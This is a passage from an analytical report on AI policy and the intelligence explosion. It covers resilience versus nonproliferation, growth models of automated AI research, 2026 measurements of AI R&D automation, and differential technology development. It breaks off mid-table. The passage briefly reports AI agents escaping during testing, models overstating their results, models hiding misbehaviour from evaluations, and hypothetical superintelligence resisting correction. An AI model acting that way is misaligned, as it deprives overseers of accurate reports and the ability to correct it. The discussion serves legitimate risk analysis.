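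Adoption barriers are also lowest inside the companies that build AI. They have the software, the computers and the expert users, and they don't need a customer's consent to use a new model for research. Ball warns that automated research could speed up AI progress dramatically while most of the public and policymakers hardly notice. If that happened, the economy could still look normal, so a normal economy is weak evidence that AI research isn't accelerating.

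Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations either. For example, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found serious software flaws on its own, including some in decades-old code, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. In early May the US administration called in the heads of five technology companies to discuss a response. The model had become a national security problem before most firms could have reorganised their work around it.

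Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 count against this, because developers were still testing the agents. If testing counts as deployment, then deployment begins well before a company releases a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction now looks less secure. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026 and found a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025, the professionals had been far ahead. A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but it will have been wrong if AI systems clearly outperform expert teams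 that have good tools.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. They reject estimates of catastrophic risk as a basis for such restrictions because forecasters have no similar past events or precise model to work from. The objection applies directly to people who would ban superintelligence because they put the chance of extinction at 10 percent.

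Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that restriction depends on a single point of control. Makers of nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To preserve that gap, governments would need ever more intrusive powers, and one cheaper training method could still close it.

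They would rather strengthen the likely targets. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and governments could pay independent experts to report flaws. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would help against a terrorist whether or not the terrorist had advice from AI. This approach has some precedent. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and although anyone could download them, they became a standard part of computer defence.

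Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that in 2026 the Trump administration briefly banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that such controls could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while vulnerable computer systems go unrepaired. A few weeks of restriction can still help if defenders use the time to repair these systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could provide that time.

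Governments neglect resilience, even though it avoids some of the conflicts over liberty that restriction causes. Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation. A president can restrict a handful of companies by decree, but protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

It also works better against misuse than against loss of control. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack, but backups would do little against a superintelligence that could stop people from correcting it. Anyone who thinks such a system is possible will also want some limits on development. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the *AI 2027* team that governments should prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

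Most of their resilience measures would be useful whichever side is right, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. But they admit that some, such as releasing models openly to encourage competition, would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. That is sensible advice for a subsidy or a regulation, which a government can withdraw, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

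## Would automated AI research make progress explode?

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology holds only if automated AI research doesn't set off an explosion. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that it may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the research runs short of something AI can't supply. Each generation of automated researchers would be better than the last but face harder problems, so an explosion depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

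### The growth condition

Economists who study this usually track the quality of AI software, A. Efficiency is one simple measure of it: if new methods let a company get the same result with half the computation, A has doubled. Let C be all the research effort that people and AI systems have put in so far. The returns to research effort, r, connect the two:

A = C^r

Doubling the cumulative effort makes the software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

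Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so the effort added each month is proportional to A. In percentage terms, C grows by this new effort divided by the effort already accumulated, which is proportional to A/C. A grows r times as fast as C. Since C equals A^(1/r), it follows that

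growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, and software improves faster as it gets better. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is less than 1, the pace falls, but the software keeps improving.

A thousandfold gain in A, for example, equals roughly three years of recent progress, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together raise effective compute (computation adjusted for the efficiency of the software) about tenfold a year. At r = 1.5 the exponent is one third, so progress ends up ten times as fast as it began, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. At r = 0.8 the exponent is −0.25, and progress slows to under a fifth of its starting speed.

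The table also shows how long the gain would take. The initial doubling time is how long A would take to double at the starting pace. The last column is based on an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as a recent figure for training efficiency.

| r | Final pace, compared with the start | Time for a 1,000-fold gain, in initial doubling times | Time if the initial doubling time is 4.5 months |
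|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 times | 26.7 | 10 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 | 3.7 years |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 3.9 | 1.5 years |

Chan and colleagues use a more general formula in their supplement, dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ, where E is the current research effort. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. They define r as λ/β, and the growth rate then varies as A^(λ − β). The simpler formula above sets λ to 1. In both versions, progress accelerates when r is above 1, but λ affects how strongly. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. With these values, progress becomes ten times faster after A grows roughly 370-fold, which they calculate would take about a year and a half. With the same r but λ = 1, A would have to grow about 3,900-fold for the same speedup.

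All this assumes that no part of the research waits for a person, that a fixed stock of chips is enough for experiments, that improved systems start work at once, and that r stays the same. The last assumption must fail eventually, because software can't improve without limit on physical hardware. The formula also leaves out any initial jump in the pace of research. A company that replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of equally good automated ones might speed up immediately, even if r were below 1 and its progress then slowed.

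The formula also describes growth in the number of researchers, while most people imagine AI systems becoming more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could work on their intelligence as well as their efficiency. But nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth, so we can't reliably add intelligence to the formula.

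### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models as a stand-in for research effort. They then compared the growth in papers with earlier estimates of how fast each field's software had become more efficient.

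Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. For language models, they give 90 percent probability to a range of 1.07 to 3.21, all of which would mean acceleration. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. On these figures, acceleration would be more likely than not if AI systems could do all the research and nothing else got in the way.

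Ho and Whitfill stress, though, that the data are weak. Counting papers on language misses work in other fields that language models depend on. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, an idea heavily inspired by computer vision. But counting all computer vision papers would include much irrelevant work. The data on results are even thinner, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field and had to assume it was constant. The data also can't separate λ from β well. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to believe because people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work.

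Chan and colleagues identify a bias that would make r look too high. Companies' computing power grew enormously over the same years, and some discoveries are valuable only in large training runs. The transformer, for example, greatly improves large models but does much less for small ones. Some of the apparent returns to research may therefore come from added computing power. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, and better tools for the model to use. These omissions would make r look too low.

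Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate that doesn't depend on counting papers. In the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold each year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, these figures give an r just below 1. This is quite different from the estimate for language models above, and it is probably too low because it ignores the outside research that OpenAI drew on.

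A more basic difficulty is that economists developed this kind of model for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply that effort by orders of magnitude in a few years. The model leaves out the fact that experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so, taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

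### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. If, as before, compute counts for two thirds of research effort, doubling the number of researchers on a fixed stock of chips raises effective effort by only about 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut the returns to a third, lowering their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6. On that assumption a software-driven explosion would die out, so how the estimates treat compute matters more than any of the problems with counting papers.

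In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. This gives the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can replace one input with the other fairly easily, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either eventually holds back the work.

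In the simpler model, the elasticity is 2.58, so extra researchers can largely make up for scarce compute, perhaps by designing better experiments. The other model measures research compute by the number of experiments it allows at the scale of the largest current models, and its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers are useless without more experiments, and vice versa. Both estimates come from the same history, in which the price of computation fell steeply but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

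Suppose a company has enough spare compute for one full-sized experiment a month. If only full-sized experiments are informative, it can test one idea a month, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, it can test a thousand. More efficient algorithms alone don't remove this limit, because they improve the experiments and the final training run equally. Automated researchers would remove it if they kept getting better at predicting, from small tests, what will work in large models. Researchers can already make some such predictions from very small models, but small tests may reveal little about methods that matter only at large scale.

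Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which of the two models is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant over time, though that is the quantity they meant to study with their second model. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

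A compute limit might also take effect only after a dramatic acceleration. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses one formula that economists might use, which treats compute and researchers as moderate complements. It implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so a company would do a year's work in about twelve days. Progress would slow as ideas became harder to find, but for a while it would still be an intelligence explosion as this report uses the term.

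Experiments could settle more of this question than further analysis of old data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Data, remaining human tasks and training time

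AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now produce their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. This method suits much of AI research, where an automated researcher can change a program, run it and measure the result. It works less well in biology, where the answer may depend on a slow and expensive laboratory test. Data could therefore limit how far AI abilities spread to other fields, even if AI systems had all the data they needed to improve AI software.

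The tasks that people still do could be a stricter limit. If people still do a tenth of the work at today's speed, research can become at most ten times faster, even if AI systems finish the rest instantly. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Anthropic's code-review bottleneck as an example.

Greater efficiency wouldn't remove this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while more capable software reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, a million extra copies of a system that can't choose a promising experiment don't help much. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks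 if it is fast enough, but there are no good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI software whose efficiency depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computation, improving the first until it uses almost none cuts the total by about half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses chips at 50 percent of capacity can at most double its speed by using them more fully.

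AI systems might become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it might have little visible effect on the wider economy.

The last limit is time. Large training runs can take three months or more, and a better system can't help with research until it exists. Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the generation time. In the simple formula, any r above 1 sends A to infinity at a definite date, but Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. No real process would reach infinity anyway, so the result doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. For example, if successive generations improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each takes three months, the total gain after a year is 1,024-fold, even though the generation time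 stays constant.

Companies can also shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues don't know how far this can go, and Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when companies can't shorten the cycle any further.

### What companies and researchers measured in 2026

Several organisations published evidence on automated research in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI performs. Anthropic had also estimated its overall speed in a risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes. In October, Google DeepMind reported on its own rate of progress (Decrypt, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet"), and Epoch AI published "Can AI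 automate AI R&D yet?", which tested whether AI models could invent a training method.

| Measurement | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-led research work at Anthropic | Claude rated a sample of the company's tasks | 1% in March, 26% in August |
| Overall research speed at Anthropic | The company's own estimate in August | Significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast |
| Rate of AI progress at Google DeepMind | An internal index of capabilities | No significant speed-up |
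| Inventing a training method (Epoch AI) | Models ran experiments and tried to match a recent human method that they hadn't seen | 15% of the human method's gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Claude Fable 5 |

Anthropic built its index from about 15,000 tasks found in July's work records, internal messages and other documents, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. The 26 percent figure refers to work in which Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

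The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is striking, even though Claude's ratings of its own work may be imprecise. But it measures how staff and AI divide the work, not how fast the company makes progress. Suppose the AI-led tasks used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now take none. All else equal, the staff would get through their work only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, because people have to check the results.

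Overall progress can also speed up less than staff productivity does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the Mythos Preview model made them roughly four times as productive. If researchers account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, making researchers four times as productive makes research about 1.6 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement that its research is faster but not yet twice as fast.

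Estimates differ on how much more productive staff would have to become to double the overall pace of progress. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guesses about 3.5 times in a July note and says this could happen within roughly a year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about five times and criticises an Anthropic estimate that implied roughly 40. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, the figure would be eight. A fourfold gain would therefore be more than enough by METR's guess, but only about a tenth of the figure implied by Anthropic's estimate.

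The productivity figures rest largely on what employees report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged earlier that its models couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. Counting lines of code is no more reliable. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR suggests that AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, or programs that nobody would have thought worth writing before.

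Google DeepMind's result is compatible with heavy use of AI. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A steady rate of progress also doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, which may have helped keep the pace from falling if discoveries were getting harder. DeepMind attributed one model's unusually good score to extra compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, so DeepMind's view may have been changing.

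Epoch AI tested models on invention, and they did much worse than people despite spending thousands of dollars on experiments. They also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. An AI system can lead much of a company's everyday research while the most valuable new ideas still come from people. If those ideas limit how fast research advances, automating the rest may have only a modest effect until AI can produce them too.

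The models themselves show some signs of acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's estimates using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed with the later Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of 4.28. The estimate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, so it isn't very informative. It also doesn't separate the contribution of automated research from that of larger training runs.

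Burtsev argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. A company that doubles its compute may advance faster without AI contributing any more to building the next generation, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may build up so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. Burtsev also finds that because companies benefit from each other's discoveries, they could form a self-amplifying system together even if none of them would alone, and measurements at one company could miss this.

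Cunningham and colleagues have tried to connect the measurements to the growth condition. On their figures, a company needs about 15 percent more software efficiency to gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also assume that each 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1 percent. A one-point gain must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive to lead to another point and sustain the acceleration. They estimate that since companies introduced coding agents, each point has made research about 9 percent more productive. Each point has thus led to about 0.6 of another, so the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

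This is the most useful calculation available, but its result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold, and if that is right and their other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the present 9 percent. They derived the 9 percent, itself a rough figure, from reported gains in engineers' productivity. Finding out whether the threshold is still some way off would take better data from inside companies, such as how much each spends on running AI researchers, on experiments and on staff.

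### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, before most of these developments. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, what might prevent it, and how companies and governments should respond.

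Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, but in 16 of the interviews the researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can already generate plenty. One doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas a model tends to learn what is typical. Epoch AI's test a year later gives this concern some support.

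Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Company researchers see new systems improve firsthand, and one said that earlier arguments about what AI couldn't do had "turned out to be false". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in that belief. Academics face a different pressure. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

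The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the team found ten of them through recommendations and professional contacts. One author, working alone, identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

The wording also makes agreement easier. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, each time faster and better, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". In the simple formula, growth is exponential when r = 1, and the percentage rate of improvement stays constant. So someone could accept part of this definition without expecting years of advances within months.

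Many participants said what evidence would change their minds. Some suggested, as a milestone, AI systems completing 40-hour tasks on their own. At the time, systems could complete software engineering tasks of about one or two hours. By the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, METR had found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR's tests could measure. Others would look for a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, which nobody has yet reported for a whole company. Outsiders might not see this happen. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to reserve AI systems that could do AI research for internal use.

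## Can institutions change the course of a technology?

A government could accept that automated AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion and still think it could do nothing about it. Technological determinists believe that technology develops by its own logic and that societies mostly have to adapt. They argue that if people can build something and profit from it, somebody will. On this view, a company or country that holds back only changes who gets there first. Vinge said the same of laws against automation.

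The argument holds if just one developer is willing to go ahead, and that developer needn't be greedy or reckless. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes this problem as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 well-meaning companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With 100 companies it is over 99 percent. But if the companies had to share their evidence and decide together, one company's mistake would no longer be enough for the system to be built.

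### What the completion conjecture leaves open

In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a more careful version of determinism, the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flying between continents, rather than particular machines. If funders neglect one way of reaching a capability, researchers may find another, or general progress may eventually make the neglected way so easy that it takes very little effort.

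Unlike the simple determinist argument, the conjecture doesn't require anybody to make money, but it does require research to continue. That condition would fail if civilisation collapsed or all research ended permanently worldwide. It would still hold under a ban on superintelligence alone, because most other research would go on. If the conjecture is true and superintelligence is possible, such a ban would therefore eventually fail.

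Nobody has shown that the conjecture is true. Bostrom points out that it would be false if some possible capability were too difficult ever to reach, or if people never got round to developing one. The historical record is biased evidence, because we remember the inventions people built and rarely hear about the ones they didn't.

Even if a technology will eventually be built, that could take a very long time. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculating machines in the 1820s, but the calculating section of one was not completed until 1991, by the Science Museum in London. Sandberg notes that engineers in Babbage's day could probably have worked precisely enough to build it. Institutions can also speed up a technology's arrival. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, probably saved a decade or more.

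People also don't have to use every capability they obtain. In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg reports that interest in such weapons appears low, although some states have developed lasers that dazzle. So determinism is a serious objection to a plan that depends on nobody ever building superintelligence, but a much weaker one to a plan that only needs to delay it by ten years for safety research.

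### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a strategy that accepts much of the determinist argument. It means delaying dangerous technologies and advancing the ones that protect against them. Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people will develop every possible technology. If a protective technology can't come before the dangerous one, it still helps to shorten the gap between them.

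Sandberg gives the example of vaccines and long sea voyages. European ships carried smallpox and other diseases to the Americas, where they killed a large part of the population. There was no strong reason why ocean travel had to come before vaccination, and Sandberg argues that the opposite order could have allowed people to prevent those epidemics. But the vaccine would also have had to reach the people at risk. Chinese doctors were inoculating patients against smallpox by 1549, but this did not protect people in Mexico.

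A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons, or replace it, as solar power can replace fossil fuels. Governments helped speed up solar power's development and adoption by funding research and subsidising early buyers. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent.

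Funding a protective technology also turns the unilateralist's curse into an advantage. If 20 foundations consider funding a neglected vaccine and 19 wrongly decline, the last one can still pay for the research. But a ban on a dangerous technology may fail if a single developer ignores it.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict which research will protect people. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. Officials saw no significant military value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft. If Cold War military censors could miss this, a committee that classifies AI research as safe or dangerous will also make mistakes.

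AI research has already produced a similar surprise. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for training AI systems on people's judgements, partly to make the systems safer. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that well-intentioned research on defence could make the risks worse, because tools that find software flaws are useful to attackers as well as defenders.

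Sandberg answers that people can sometimes predict well enough. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Since 1994, mathematicians have known that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption used on the internet. In 2024 the US government published its first standards for encryption designed to resist such a computer. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the strategy requires people to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and that both are "sometimes viable".

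Sandberg finds that general-purpose technologies are the hardest to sort because their effects are indirect and mixed. This suggests using the strategy more narrowly for AI. A funder can be fairly confident that better screening of synthetic DNA orders will protect people, but it is much harder to know whether a new way of making models follow instructions will mainly improve safety or mainly help companies sell more powerful models.

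Defence may also leave gaps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on it, because protective technologies would have to work well enough in every relevant field. A terrorist who can't get past a country's vaccines may attack its power grid instead. Bostrom thinks the strategy also can't solve a problem in which attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

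An intelligence explosion would make the order of discoveries more important and harder to control. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that superintelligence could help someone invent a cheap device that could destroy humanity. If researchers found a defence within months of that invention, a small difference in timing could decide whether the defence was ready in time.

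Automated researchers will probably progress fastest on problems where they can measure success. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that safety will lag behind capabilities for this reason. It is easier to check whether a model solves more mathematics problems than whether it has become more honest, because a model that hides its misbehaviour may get the same score as one that has stopped misbehaving. To keep safety level with capabilities, a company might have to reserve a larger share of its compute for safety than it does when people do the research.

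### Acting before the effects are known

Even a government that can influence a technology has to decide when to act. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can change it fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, early knowledge is poor partly because the technology is still changing and many of its effects appear only once it is widely used.

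In 1928, for example, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable, so CFCs seemed safer. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. By then, people all over the world had refrigerators and spray cans that contained CFCs.

A fast acceleration would leave less time to correct a harm after learning about it. Suppose a technology's harms become clear after 10 years, people come to depend on it after 15, and a government needs two years to pass a law. The government has five years to act, which is enough. If everything except the legislature moved ten times as fast, the harms would become clear after one year and people would depend on the technology six months later, so the law would come 18 months too late.

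This example may overstate dependence, because adoption could stay slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But society usually learns about a technology's effects by adopting it, and a company might develop three more generations of a model before hospitals finished testing the first, leaving regulators with good evidence only about obsolete systems. Meanwhile, the company itself could come to depend on its newest system for research.

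Unlike CFCs, AI has been the subject of warnings for decades, from people such as Good. But a legislator can't work out from a general warning which training method to forbid or where to set a capability threshold. Better forecasts would help, and AI systems may provide some of them.

Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not think better prediction would solve the dilemma. For AI, following this advice means keeping a model on a company's own computers, where the company can withdraw it, instead of publishing it for anyone to download. It also means keeping enough human researchers to continue the work if the company has to switch off its automated ones. Both precautions cost money in ordinary times, and companies would have to take them before knowing whether they needed them.

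### A formal account of steering

In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) work out which innovations a government should encourage if it cares about workers' jobs and wages. An innovation is more desirable if it complements workers rather than replacing them, if labour accounts for a large part of the cost of the goods involved, and if the workers it helps are relatively poor. A navigation system, for instance, lets people who don't know a city work there as drivers, while a self-driving car replaces drivers.

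The model compares the technology that companies choose with the one that an imaginary planner would choose for society. In the simplest case, explained by Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) in an earlier draft, the planner can influence technology but can't move money from one person to another. The planner should make a small change in technology if

Σ θᵢ × uᵢ′ × ΔEᵢ > 0

Here ΔEᵢ is the change in person i's earnings, uᵢ′ is how much an extra dollar improves that person's life, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person. The sum runs over everyone in the economy.

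Suppose an innovation raises the income of a machine's owners by $3 for every $1 that workers lose. The planner gives everyone's welfare equal weight, but an extra dollar does four times as much good for a worker as for an owner. The net effect on welfare is 3 − 4 = −1, so the planner should discourage the innovation, even though it makes the economy richer overall.

If the planner could redistribute money for free, it would be better to adopt the innovation and have the owners pay the workers $1. But taxes and benefits cost money to administer and change how people behave. If the owners have to give up $2 for each dollar that reaches the workers, everyone can still end up at least as well off as before. If they have to give up $4, compensation costs them more than they gained, and steering is better. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more where the social safety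 net is less efficient.

As machines reduce the value of human labour, the case for steering technology at first grows stronger, because workers become poorer and need larger transfers, which cost more for each dollar delivered. But the choice of technology also affects wages less and less. In Korinek and Stiglitz's (2025) version of the model, that effect falls to zero as the value of labour does.

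Once machines do enough of the work, a government does better to let companies use the most productive technology and redistribute the proceeds than to steer them towards technology that favours labour. If machines did nearly everything, for example, choosing a more labour-friendly technology might cost the economy $3 and raise wages by only 10 cents. Even a wasteful tax system that takes $4 from owners to deliver $1 to workers could give them the same 10 cents for 40 cents. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests a universal income that grows with the income from machines.

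Governments already steer technology in this sense, often without meaning to. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the US tax system taxes labour more heavily than anything else, which encourages companies to replace workers. Lower taxes on labour would push innovation in the other direction without officials having to judge individual inventions. Governments can also attach conditions to research grants. An intelligence explosion might leave little time for these measures, because labour could lose most of its value within a few years. A government would then need a working system of redistribution before that happened.

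The model is about labour and leaves out catastrophes such as the accidental release of a virus or an AI system escaping control. It also leaves out rival countries that might choose differently from the planner. Redistribution can replace steering in the model because money can make up for lost wages. No payment could make up for human extinction, so the threshold gives no reason to stop steering dangerous research once AI becomes very capable.

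### Four attempts to control a technology

The four attempts in the table range from a voluntary pause by scientists to a treaty that nearly every country has joined.

| Attempt | Who acted | Main lever | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The US government, through the United Nations | International control of dangerous nuclear work | It never took effect |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Governments | A legal ban without inspections | It is still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it for almost two decades |
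| Asilomar conference, 1975 | Biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health | A voluntary pause, then safety rules tied to grants | The pause lasted seven months, and the rules survive in a looser form |
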